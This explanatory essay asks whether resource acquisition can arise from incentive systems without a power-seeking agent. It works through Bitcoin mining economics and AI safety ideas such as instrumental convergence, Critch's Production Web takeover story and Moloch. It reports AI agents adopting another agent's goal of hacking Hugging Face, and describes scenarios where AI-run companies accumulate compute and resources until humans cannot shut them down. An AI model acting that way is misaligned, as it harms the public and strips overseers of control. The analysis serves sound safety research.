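# Can resource acquisition emerge from incentive systems without any power-seeking agent?

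## What it means to acquire resources without a power-seeking agent

A system acquires resources when it comes to control or consume more energy, hardware, money or other scarce inputs over time. A growing city does this, and so does a company that buys up farmland. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, mostly discuss resource acquisition as something that agents do on purpose, because resources help with so many goals. But some systems grow very large although nobody intended the system as a whole to do so. The network behind the digital currency Bitcoin is a well-measured example.

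Computers around the world keep Bitcoin's shared ledger of payments without a central bank. Miners, the people and firms who run the costly part of the computation, receive new coins and transaction fees in return. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Blockchain Network Sustainability Index*, the whole network used 4.74 megawatt-hours of electricity between January 2009 and July 2010, less than an average American home uses in a year. By June 2024 it was using about 138 terawatt-hours a year, according to an estimate in the same centre's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. Even a slightly lower estimate rivals the annual consumption of Sweden, Norway or the Netherlands, according to Khaleej Times's *How much power does bitcoin really use?* (2026). No miner aimed for that total. Each miner wants coins that sell for more than the electricity costs,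 and would be better off if all the others used less.

This complicates a common way of reasoning about large resource-gathering structures. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an observer who finds such structures on an alien world. The observer can infer that somebody chose them as a strategy without knowing the goal, because many different goals would have led to the same strategy. Someone looking at Bitcoin's warehouses of machines might reason the same way. They would be right about each warehouse, since an owner chose to build it, but it is much less clear that anybody chose the network as a whole as a strategy for some goal.

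### The basic terms

An incentive system is a set of rules that pays anyone who takes certain actions. With a deposit on glass bottles, for example, whoever returns the bottle gets the money. Bitcoin mining works the same way. Miners receive cryptocurrency for supplying computing power, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), and the payment does not depend on who they are or why they want it.

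A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome, and would choose differently if those effects changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea formally in causal terms. One of its examples is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

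*Discovering Agents* gives a numerical example in which a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70; if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had the chance to notice the change starts going left, and this switch is the evidence of agency.

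Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for many trained AI systems. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system if its behaviour is frozen. So whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that made it.

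Not everyone accepts such a test as conclusive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because calling a system goal-directed only reports how well some formal model fits it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related problem for mathematicians: researchers still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either one in an AI system. People who disagree about the theory can still check the result of the counterfactual test. A mining firm passes if it switches off its machines when electricity costs more than the coins are worth. The test does not determine whether to draw the system's boundary around the manager, the firm or the whole industry.

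Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, options or control because they help with further goals. A politician who raises money years before an election, with no plan yet for spending it, is seeking power. A collector who buys stamps only because she loves them also acquires resources, but not to serve a further goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats resources, information and survival as ways for an agent to increase its power to reach its goals.

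More resources are not always worth having, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares a set of plans open to a system, Π₁, with a larger set, Π₂, that contains all of Π₁. If V* is the best expected value the system can reach with a given set, then V*(Π₂) ≥ V*(Π₁), provided that the old plans keep their value and require nothing extra to keep. If the two sides are equal, the extra options are useless. Real acquisition also takes time and can provoke others to respond, which breaks the condition, so an agent with goals may have good reason to leave resources alone.

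Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win a yacht race both have reason to raise money. Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests it with decision theory and finds that rationality favours certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents have reason to seek power, but doubts how much can be predicted from it. Even if the thesis is true, it does not follow that whatever gathers resources is an agent, so the alien-world inference is only as good as the case for ruling out other causes.

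Selection is one such cause. Under selection, variants that gain resources grow and those that lose them decline, whether or not any agent intends it. Suppose bakeries that open at six survive, those that open at nine go out of business, and newcomers copy the survivors. The town ends up with early bakeries, even if no owner ever compared opening hours. Selection requires variation, heredity (here, the copying) and differences in how well the variants spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from evolutionary biology.

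### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that resource acquisition can happen "without a power-seeking agent" may mean any of these:

- **(a)** A total can grow though no participant aims at the total.
- **(b)** A total can grow though no participant has goals at all.
- **(c)** The growth can be instrumental, meaning that resources are a means to further ends for whoever gathers them.

If (b) is true of a system, then so is (a), because participants without goals cannot aim at a total, but (a) can be true without (b). Claim (c) requires a participant to gather resources as a means to some goal, so it cannot be true of a participant that has no goals. Claims (a) and (c) can both be true, since everyone may gather resources for their own ends while nobody cares about the total.

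People with goals can produce an outcome that none of them aims at, such as a traffic jam. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) put 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres around. They asked the drivers only to cruise at about 30 kilometres an hour and to follow the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed at first, but small differences in the gaps between cars grew because each driver who braked made the next one brake. Within about three minutes, five cars were standing in a jam. The jam moved backwards around the circle at roughly 20 kilometres an hour as cars joined at the back and left at the front. A jam is not a stock of resources, so it supports (a) only by analogy. But every driver had a goal, which rules out (b), and the jam was no use to anyone, which rules out (c).

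Trees competing for light in a forest are a better match for resource acquisition. When one tree grows taller, it takes light from its neighbours, and taller variants spread. Once all the trees are tall, each gets about as much light as before but has a trunk that takes more resources to maintain. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* calls this "competitive overinvestment" and describes a model, published by Farrior in 2014, in which the escalation continues until the trees have nothing left for reproduction. In experiments, soybeans that shared a pot also put more into roots and less into seeds than soybeans with their own pots, although the resources per plant were the same. In a simulation described in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, the tree shapes that evolved were always far from the most productive ones, because competition for light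 forced the trees to build large trunks.

Claims (a) and (b) hold for the forest on the ordinary understanding of goals. Claim (c) fails in the strict sense used here because, although a trunk helps a tree reach light, no tree chose to build one for that reason.

The thermostat problem also applies to forests. Farrior's model has a second version in which each tree's light comes partly from its own patch of ground, so a tree that outgrows its neighbours gains only half as much. In that version the escalation stops early, and the forest settles at a height where it can still reproduce. Evolution therefore produces different trees when the effects of height change. A tree on its own, like the thermostat, does not adapt to changed effects, but a tree together with the evolutionary process that shaped it does, and on the wider reading of the test that combination might count as an agent. Anyone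 who uses forests as proof of (b) has to explain why evolution should not be counted as part of the agent.

A firm that hoards cash shows the reverse pattern. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, found that the average American firm had increased its cash relative to its assets, apparently as a precaution, because cash flows had become riskier and firms were spending more on research and development. The cash was a means of getting through bad years, so (c) holds. A firm has goals, so (b) fails. Condition (a) fails for the firm's own reserve, because its managers decide how much to keep, but it holds for the country, where no one decided that the average should rise. Whether (a) holds thus depends on which total is meant, and the same distinction applies to a mining company's electricity bill and the network's.

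### Why the source of the growth matters for AI

If resource acquisition comes from individual agents, the obvious remedy is to make each agent safe. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, so the goal has to be right. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Even so, giving each agent better goals and firmer limits would be a sensible place to start.

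If resource acquisition comes from incentives, making individual agents safe may not prevent it. Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market to see what competition alone would do. Each run had twenty copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer to an arithmetic problem. In one version of the market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token, or small chunk of text, they produced. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts. The agents had no knowledge of the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

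After 25 rounds, accuracy in the market with fines had risen from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. That market paid the same for right and wrong answers, so agents gained nothing by making mistakes. The charge lowered accuracy indirectly, because agents that wrote less got more sums wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that a payment rule can reshape a population whose members know nothing about the rule, but it is weaker evidence about resource acquisition. Token use rose from 312 to 443 in the market with fines, even though tokens were free there. But it also rose to 383 in a control group from which the researchers removed agents at random, and the difference between the two groups was too small to attribute to selection. Each participant had the goal of answering a sum but no goal concerning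 money, so the result is closer to (a) than to (b). The researchers also wrote the rule that copied profitable prompts, and a real market would need an equivalent mechanism.

Outside the laboratory, resources might accumulate through a feedback loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one in which more capable AI agents negotiate better deals, earn more money and buy more computing power, which makes them more capable still. The first step has experimental support, but the full loop is an extrapolation. Reputation can build up in a similar way, because agents with good reputations attract more business, which improves their reputations further. Neither loop requires an agent that wants to dominate. The same paper notes that such loops are "not specific to agents", though AI agents could run through them much faster than people do. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) holds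 that control over who gets what can create lasting inequality even if no agent has that as an objective. It asks researchers to check whether the institutions that emerge among AI agents remain compatible with human values, as well as whether each agent follows its instructions. If the institutions do not remain compatible, the solution would have to include changing the payment rules.

There are three competing explanations for the Bitcoin network's growing electricity use. The first is that competition for a reward is enough to drive up resource use, whatever the competitors are like. The second is that the growth comes from miners pursuing profit, so its source is still agents with goals, even though none of them aimed for the network's total consumption. The third is that the network itself is the agent and the miners are its parts.

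## How proof of work turns a reward into electricity use

Bitcoin's miners use proof of work to agree on a shared ledger. They compete, through costly trial-and-error computation, for the right to add the next block of payments and collect a reward. The reward stays the same however much computation they do, and this rule explains most of the network's electricity use.

### One block, step by step

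Someone who wants to pay in bitcoin sends the payment to the network's computers. Each computer checks the digital signature and confirms that the payer has enough coins and has not already spent them. The payment then waits with other unconfirmed payments, and a miner picks from these to fill the next block. Space in a block is limited, so miners usually take the payments with the highest fees for the space they occupy. They do this because it earns them more money. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that Bitcoin's rules do not require this order.

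Next, the miner writes a header, a short summary of the block. It contains a fingerprint of all the payments in the block, the fingerprint of the previous block, the time, the current target, and a number called the nonce that the miner can change at will. The fingerprints come from a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one. Under SHA-256, Bitcoin's hash function, the hash of "ccaf" begins with 50896e and that of "CCAF" with 17c791. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a desired output to an input that produces it.

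The other computers accept the block only if the hash of its header, read as a number, is below the target. So the miner tries a nonce, computes the hash, and tries another nonce if the hash is too high. Failed attempts bring the miner no closer to success, so a machine that has run for a year without finding a block has the same chance on its next try as an identical new machine has on its first. The time between blocks can therefore range from seconds to more than an hour.

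The winner sends the block to the other computers, which can check the nonce with a single hash, although finding it took an enormous number. They also confirm that the payments are valid and that the winner has not claimed too much. If a miner awarded herself 100 new coins, they would reject the block, and she would have wasted her electricity. An honest winner currently gets 3.125 new coins plus the fees, and the number of new coins halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The losers get nothing for that block. Everyone then starts on a new header that contains the winner's hash. The energy used for mining also protects the ledger, because anyone who later altered an old payment would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it.

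### The difficulty adjustment

Bitcoin's software aims for one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, each computer on the network applies the same formula:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 20,160 minutes ÷ the minutes that the last 2,016 blocks took

A higher difficulty means a lower target, which fewer hashes meet. *Taxing Bitcoin* (Podhorsky, 2022) gives the example of 2,016 blocks arriving in seven days. That is 288 blocks a day, twice the intended 144, so the difficulty doubles.

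Actual changes are usually smaller. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), blocks arrived every 9 minutes and 18 seconds on average between 14 and 27 November 2026. The difficulty then rose by 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. In the period before that, blocks had taken 11 minutes and 1 second, and the difficulty had fallen by 9.13%. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) calculates that this cut made each hash about 10% more likely to succeed, because the chance of success is inversely proportional to the difficulty.

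Because of the adjustment, extra machines produce no lasting increase in blocks. Suppose the whole network is ten identical machines, each with a different owner, and each machine finds 14.4 blocks a day. If every owner buys a second machine, the network finds 288 blocks a day until the next adjustment. Then the difficulty doubles, and the twenty machines together find 144 blocks a day. Each owner is back to 14.4 blocks a day but pays twice as much for electricity.

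Each owner still had a good reason to buy another machine. If one owner adds a machine and the others do not, she has two of the eleven machines and finds about 26 blocks a day once the difficulty has adjusted. The other nine owners drop to about 13 each, and her whole gain comes from their losses.

The difficulty also makes it possible to work out how fast the network is computing. At the lowest difficulty, which is 1, a random hash succeeds about once in 2³² tries, or once in 4.3 billion. In general:

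expected hashes per block = difficulty × 2³²

For a difficulty of 134.82 trillion, this gives 1.3482 × 10¹⁴ × 4.295 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.79 × 10²³ hashes. Dividing by 600 seconds gives 9.65 × 10²⁰ hashes per second, or 965 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion hashes). At that hash rate, blocks would arrive ten minutes apart on average. In the second half of November they arrived every 558 seconds, so the actual hash rate was higher, about 1,038 exahashes per second. Published figures for the network's hash rate come from this kind of calculation, because nobody counts the hashes themselves.

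### Why spending rises towards the reward

The difficulty adjustment responds to the number of machines, but it does not determine how many machines people will run. For that, let R be the value of the block reward, H the network's total capacity, and c the cost of running one unit of capacity for the time it takes to find a block. Each unit earns R/H per block on average. If R/H is greater than c, somebody can make money by adding a unit. Under free entry, where anyone may join, people keep adding capacity until the expected profit is gone. At that point R/H = c, and so:

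H = R/c, and total spending cH = R

If the reward is worth $200,000 and a unit of capacity costs $10 per block, the network grows to 20,000 units. If the reward doubles, the network grows to 40,000 units and spending doubles too. If instead the cost of a unit falls to $5, the network also grows to 40,000 units, but spending stays at $200,000.

With a fixed number of miners, spending stops short of the reward. Economists describe this situation as a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. In the simplest version, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, which is how mining works. A miner with capacity h expects a profit per block of

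R × h/H − c × h

If she adds capacity, her share rises, but H rises too, which lowers the earnings of the machines she already has. Her profit is highest when R(H − h)/H² = c. If there are n equal miners, each has h = H/n, and total spending is

cH = R(n − 1)/n

Two miners together spend half the reward, ten spend 90%, and a hundred spend 99%. With n miners and a reward of R, each miner keeps a profit of R/n².

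The two results agree if each miner also pays a fixed cost F per block, such as rent. Newcomers join until each miner's profit before this cost, R/n², just covers F. The fixed costs then total n × R/n² = R/n, and adding the R(n − 1)/n that miners spend on computation gives R. Free entry still uses up the whole reward, but part of it goes to fixed costs instead of computation.

Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, reach the same conclusion with a more detailed model. They treat mining as a race between identical competitors, like firms racing to make an invention. A fixed number of miners may keep some profit, but if entry is free, the total cost of mining equals the prize. For a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources the network uses, and the difficulty determines only how long a block takes. Halving the target time to five minutes, with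 the same prize per block, would double resource use because miners would compete for twice as many prizes in the same period.

Ma and colleagues also consider a monopolist, a single miner with the same software and reward. She would win every block whatever she spent, so she would spend as little as possible. The difficulty would fall to suit her one machine, which could be a laptop. A large reward therefore makes electricity use grow only if rivals can enter and compete for it. The derivation also assumes that miners respond to profit, since capacity stops at R/c only if people stop buying machines that would lose money.

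Some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Real miners pay different prices for electricity, so those with cheap power can still profit when the least efficient miner only breaks even. Total spending is then somewhat below the reward. The model also assumes that each miner must complete a set number of computations, whereas each real hash has the same chance of success however many came before it. This assumption would give large miners an advantage they do not really have, but it does not undermine the free-entry result, which requires only that profits fall to zero. Ma and colleagues do not model what competition contributes to the network's security, so their result concerns only costs.

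The most important assumption is that the value of the reward is given, but Podhorsky lets the price of a coin depend on how many coins miners produce. Without the difficulty adjustment, new miners would create extra coins and push the price down. The adjustment limits the supply, which keeps the price up, but miners spend the additional revenue on electricity as they compete for it. The adjustment can therefore affect electricity use by changing the value of the reward. Podhorsky compares a rise in difficulty to a percentage tax on the price of a coin, except that the money goes to electricity suppliers instead of a government. Using data from March 2014 to January 2019, Podhorsky estimates a net loss to miners and users of $373.8 million, about a tenth of the network's electricity costs over that period.

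If that is right, a real tax could replace some of the waste. A tax on the price of a coin would discourage people from starting to mine, so the difficulty would rise less, and the government would collect money that miners would otherwise spend on power. Podhorsky estimates that an average initial tax of 35% would have offset the extra electricity costs caused by difficulty adjustments.

### Why efficient chips need not cut the power bill

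Mining machines have become far more efficient. Podhorsky compares two machines that Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, released five years apart. The newer Antminer S11 needed 3.5% as much energy per hash as the original S1. If the network had kept computing at the same speed, such machines would have cut its electricity use by more than 96%.

The Bitcoin network's hash rate rose from 2.4 exahashes per second at the end of 2016 to 796 at the end of 2024, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In the year to June 2024, the energy needed per hash fell by 24% but total electricity use rose by 17%, so the hash rate must have grown by about half.

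The free-entry result explains why. If miners spend a share s of their revenue on electricity and pay a price p for each kilowatt-hour, the network's electricity use is

E = s × R/p

where R is now the reward over the whole period in question. The efficiency of the machines does not appear in this formula. If everyone switches to machines that do twice as many hashes per kilowatt-hour, the hash rate doubles, and so does the difficulty. Each miner then earns the same number of coins for the same amount of power. Better chips can still reduce electricity use if they are so expensive that miners spend more of their revenue on hardware and less on power. If s fell from 60% to 50%, for example, electricity use would fall by a sixth.

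An individual miner cannot ignore the better machines, though. On 6 December 2026, miners were earning a record low of $19.04 a day for each petahash per second (a thousandth of an exahash per second), as Belov reported in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026). These are Belov's figures for two Bitmain machines, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour:

| | Antminer S21 XP (newer) | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
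|---|---|---|
| Trillion hashes per second | 270 | 120 |
| Power use | 3,645 watts | 2,760 watts |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Electricity cost per day | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Highest power price it can cover | about 5.9 cents | about 3.5 cents |

The owner of the older machine has to find cheaper power, replace the machine or switch it off. Efficiency largely determines who can afford to mine, but the network's electricity use depends more on the reward and the price of power.

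### How mining pools can raise total use

At a difficulty of 134.82 trillion, a miner with a single S21 XP would find a block and earn its reward about once every 68 years on average. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the rewards.

The pool's server sends each member a block to work on and sets an easier target than the real one. When a member finds a hash that meets the easier target, they send it in as a "share", which proves that they have been hashing. Occasionally a share also meets the real target, which usually adds a block to the ledger and earns the pool the block reward. Some pools divide each reward in proportion to recent shares. Others pay a fixed amount per share even when the pool finds fewer blocks than expected, and generally charge higher fees for taking on that risk.

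Pools can attract more machines even though they create no new rewards. Suppose a coin is worth $40,000. A block is then worth $125,000 in new coins, and our miner's one chance in 68 each year is worth about $1,840 on average. Running her machine costs about $1,600 a year in electricity. If she dislikes risk, she may value that chance at only $1,200, so she would not mine on her own. In a pool she can expect a fairly steady $1,840 a year, less fees, so mining is worthwhile. When many people are in her position, miners keep entering for longer, and total spending ends up closer to the full reward.

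Lin William Cong, Zhiguo He and Jiasun Li have argued on these grounds that pools intensify the competition and increase the network's energy use. The size of the effect depends on how much miners dislike risk. If they cared only about average profit, as Podhorsky assumes, spreading the risk would make no difference. Pooling may also matter less for the large companies that now do much of the mining, because they find blocks more often and their shareholders can hold other investments.

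The n in the contest formula should count the owners of machines rather than the pools they join, because the owners mostly decide how many machines to run and can move to another pool almost instantly. Four pools coordinated 78% of the hash rate in the second half of 2024, and setting n = 4 would put spending at only 75% of the reward. But machine owners are far more numerous, so the small number of pools does little to weaken the free-entry result.

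### Estimating the network's electricity use

The formula E = s × R/p gives a rough estimate of a year's electricity use. At 3.125 coins a block and 144 blocks a day, miners receive 164,250 new coins a year. If a coin sells for $70,000, the new coins are worth about $11.5 billion. If miners spend 60% of that, or $6.9 billion, on power at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, they use about 138 terawatt-hours. The calculation leaves out transaction fees, which BTC Mining Markets put at only 0.61% of the value of the new coins in late November 2026.

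The result equals Cambridge's estimate for June 2024, but the exact match is a coincidence. Using the median electricity price from Cambridge's survey, 4.5 cents, instead of five cents would raise the result to 153 terawatt-hours. Keeping the price at five cents but lowering the share spent on power to 50% would reduce it to 115. The share is especially uncertain. The surveyed firms reported that electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating expenses, but those expenses exclude the cost of their machines.

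The formula also describes where the network settles in the long run, but prices can change much faster than the network adjusts. Reuters' *Bitcoin down 13.8% at $41,399* (2026) reports a price of about $41,400 on 5 December 2026. At that price, the formula gives 82 terawatt-hours a year, but the late-November hash rate would have required about 123 if every machine on the network had been as efficient as an S21 XP. The hash rate had not collapsed by 6 December, since Belov reports an expected difficulty cut of only 6.59% at the next adjustment.

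The gap arises because miners have already paid for their machines. Running them reduces the miners' losses as long as the revenue covers the electricity, even if it will never repay the purchase price. On 6 December, electricity for an S21 XP took 85% of the machine's revenue, not 60%. So s, the share of revenue spent on electricity, rises when the coin price drops, and electricity use falls more slowly than the reward.

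Nobody can meter the whole network, because its machines are scattered around the world and many owners do not report what they use. Cambridge estimates its electricity use in two ways. For its 2025 report, it surveyed 49 mining firms that together ran about 48% of the network's computing power, and estimated that the industry's machines used 28.2 joules per trillion hashes on average. Multiplying this by the hash rate at the time, about 557 exahashes per second, gives a constant demand of 15.7 gigawatts, or about 138 terawatt-hours a year. The hash rate is fairly well known, so most of the uncertainty is in the efficiency figure. Three-quarters of the computing power that firms reported was in the United States, and miners elsewhere may use older or newer machines.

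The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* describes the other method, which the centre uses for its daily index and which does not require a survey. Each day, the centre calculates which of more than 100 listed mining machines could earn more than their electricity costs at five cents per kilowatt-hour. At the revenue that Belov reported for 6 December, a machine would be profitable if it used less than about 15.9 joules per trillion hashes. That includes the S21 XP, which uses 13.5, but excludes the S19K Pro, which uses 23. The index averages this threshold over 14 days because miners do not switch off their machines after one unprofitable day.

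The centre then calculates three figures. For the lower limit, it assumes that everyone uses the most efficient machine available and that cooling and other overheads add only 1%. For the upper limit, it assumes that everyone uses the least efficient machine that still makes money and that overheads add 20%. For the best guess, it assumes a mixture of profitable machines, weighted towards newer models, and overheads of 10%. The centre calls both limits purely hypothetical and acknowledges that a different electricity price could change the results substantially.

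Other researchers have reached quite different figures. Among the estimates the centre lists, the investment firm CoinShares put the network's use at 89 terawatt-hours a year in January 2022, and De Vries and colleagues put it at 117 a month later. The website Digiconomist had a running estimate of 204. These estimates show only the rough scale of the network's use, so small differences between them mean little.

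A more recent estimate from Cambridge is higher. Alexander Neumueller, who leads its research on the subject, presented a preliminary figure of about 190 terawatt-hours a year for December 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is 38% more than in June 2024, even though machines had become more efficient. The new survey covered a little more than half of the network's computing power, and the firms that responded may not be typical. Electricity use may also have changed after December, since the difficulty was about 20% below its October 2025 peak by mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

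The daily index also assumes that miners pursue profit, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that they do. It puts electricity use at zero before July 2010, because coins had no market price and mining could not have been profitable. But a few enthusiasts were already mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that they used fewer than 85 processors a day just before prices began. Miners' own reports are better evidence. The firms in Cambridge's survey said that they had cut their electricity use by a total of 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023 by switching machines off or turning them down.

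## The view that competition under a reward is enough

The free-entry formula, cH = R, sets miners' total spending equal to the reward. It contains nothing about who the miners are or what they want the money for. On one view, the growth needs no further explanation, because people will use up resources wherever they can compete for a reward, and it hardly matters who they are.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the fullest statement of this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because the group ends up at the same place no matter who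 is in front choosing the route. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to change the whole group's mind.

He suspects that a robust process usually has a control loop, some kind of feedback that corrects the process when it goes off course. In the restaurant case, the walkers supply the feedback because they all want to eat together. So a process can be robust and agent-agnostic even if everyone involved intends the result. Showing that a total can grow without anyone aiming at it also requires a case where the participants want something else.

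### What happens when one miner leaves

Mining is such a case. It needs people to build machines, run them, sell electricity, operate pools and buy coins, and many different companies can fill each role. The difficulty adjustment is a control loop that keeps the time between blocks steady. A different loop governs electricity use, in which people add machines when mining is profitable and switch them off when it isn't.

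In the earlier example, a $200,000 reward and a cost of $10 per unit of capacity give a network of 20,000 units. If the owner of 2,000 units quits out of concern for the climate just after a difficulty adjustment, blocks arrive about every 11 minutes and 7 seconds. The other miners earn the same per day as before, because each hash still has the same chance of success. After 2,016 blocks, or about fifteen and a half days, the difficulty falls by 10%. Each remaining unit then earns $200,000 ÷ 18,000 = $11.11 per block and still costs $10, so people add machines until there are 20,000 units again. The network then uses as much electricity as it did before the owner quit, and other people earn that owner's former share of the rewards.

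This assumes that newcomers can mine as cheaply as the owner who left. If they have to pay $10.50 per unit, they stop at about 19,050 units ($200,000 ÷ $10.50), leaving the network almost 5% smaller. Miners' identities therefore matter to the extent that they affect costs. A change in the reward has a much larger effect. A 35% tax on every miner's reward would shrink the network to 13,000 units, whoever owned them.

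Critch expects something similar with advanced AI. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may not stop a harmful process, and may be harder than changing the structure around it. He therefore treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own goals produce a good result.

In the mining example, competition explains why spending followed the reward, but not why the reward became so large. Entry and exit move spending up or down towards the reward. Electricity use grew so much because the price of a coin rose to tens of thousands of dollars. And the missing 2,000 units come back only because somebody notices a profit and wants it. It doesn't matter which profit-seekers take part, but the process would not work in the same way with people who ignored profit.

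### The Production Web

Critch's main example is the Production Web, a story about the end of humanity. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning skills. Competing technology companies use it to build software that helps managers, and managers soon find that the software can do most of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until together they need nothing from outside to operate. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

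For a while, people get many cheap goods. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies, so governments lose the records they would need to follow what is happening. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Competition law offers little help because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

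Critch then rewrites the story with the same ending each time. In one version, companies automate engineering first and management later. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Critch attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop by favouring faster production over slower, regardless of who does the producing.

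A faster version involves decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on software and make deals automatically. A fictional company launches a currency called GasCoin, along with free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. The DAOs arrange deals between businesses and take a commission in GasCoin. Within a week, most of them identify that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, so they acquire computing power to develop some. By the second year, three DAOs are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

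The DAOs in this version buy computing power because it helps them earn money, which is ordinary instrumental behaviour for agents with goals. The story therefore illustrates the claim that a total can grow without any participant aiming to increase it, but not the stronger claim that this can happen when no participant has goals.

The stories are weaker evidence than the mining example. Critch chose how each version ends, so their shared ending does not show that a real economy would end the same way. He argues that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the competitive forces in them are realistic. A reviewer who admired the post thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what a company does. Anyone can check each step that brings the machines back in the mining calculation, but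 the Production Web has no equivalent calculation of how much a company loses by automating slowly.

Critch writes that if the Production Web came true, one could blame the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure, and both explanations could be right, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The remedy under the first explanation is to give every agent a strong preference against harming humanity, and under the second it is to reduce the pressure and make cooperation easier. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good, and supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for companies to compete to supply AI regulation.

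He declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who still want to, he offers an informal test: the process must have a boundary that cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and it must tend to keep working when someone interferes with one of those agents. There is at least a reasonable case that the mining network passes this test.

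### Moloch

Seven years earlier, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) made much the same argument without the technical vocabulary. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for what is wrong with modern society. The essay's central question, quoted in the excerpt collection *Notes From Moloch*, is "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" The poem's answer is Moloch. Alexander finds the name useful because imagining the system as an agent makes it obvious how unlike an agent it is.

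Alexander explains this with the "multipolar trap". People competing for some advantage find that they can gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice outcompete those who don't, until everyone has made it. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but they are all worse off. The ten mine owners in the earlier example fell into this kind of trap when each bought a second machine and found no more blocks than before.

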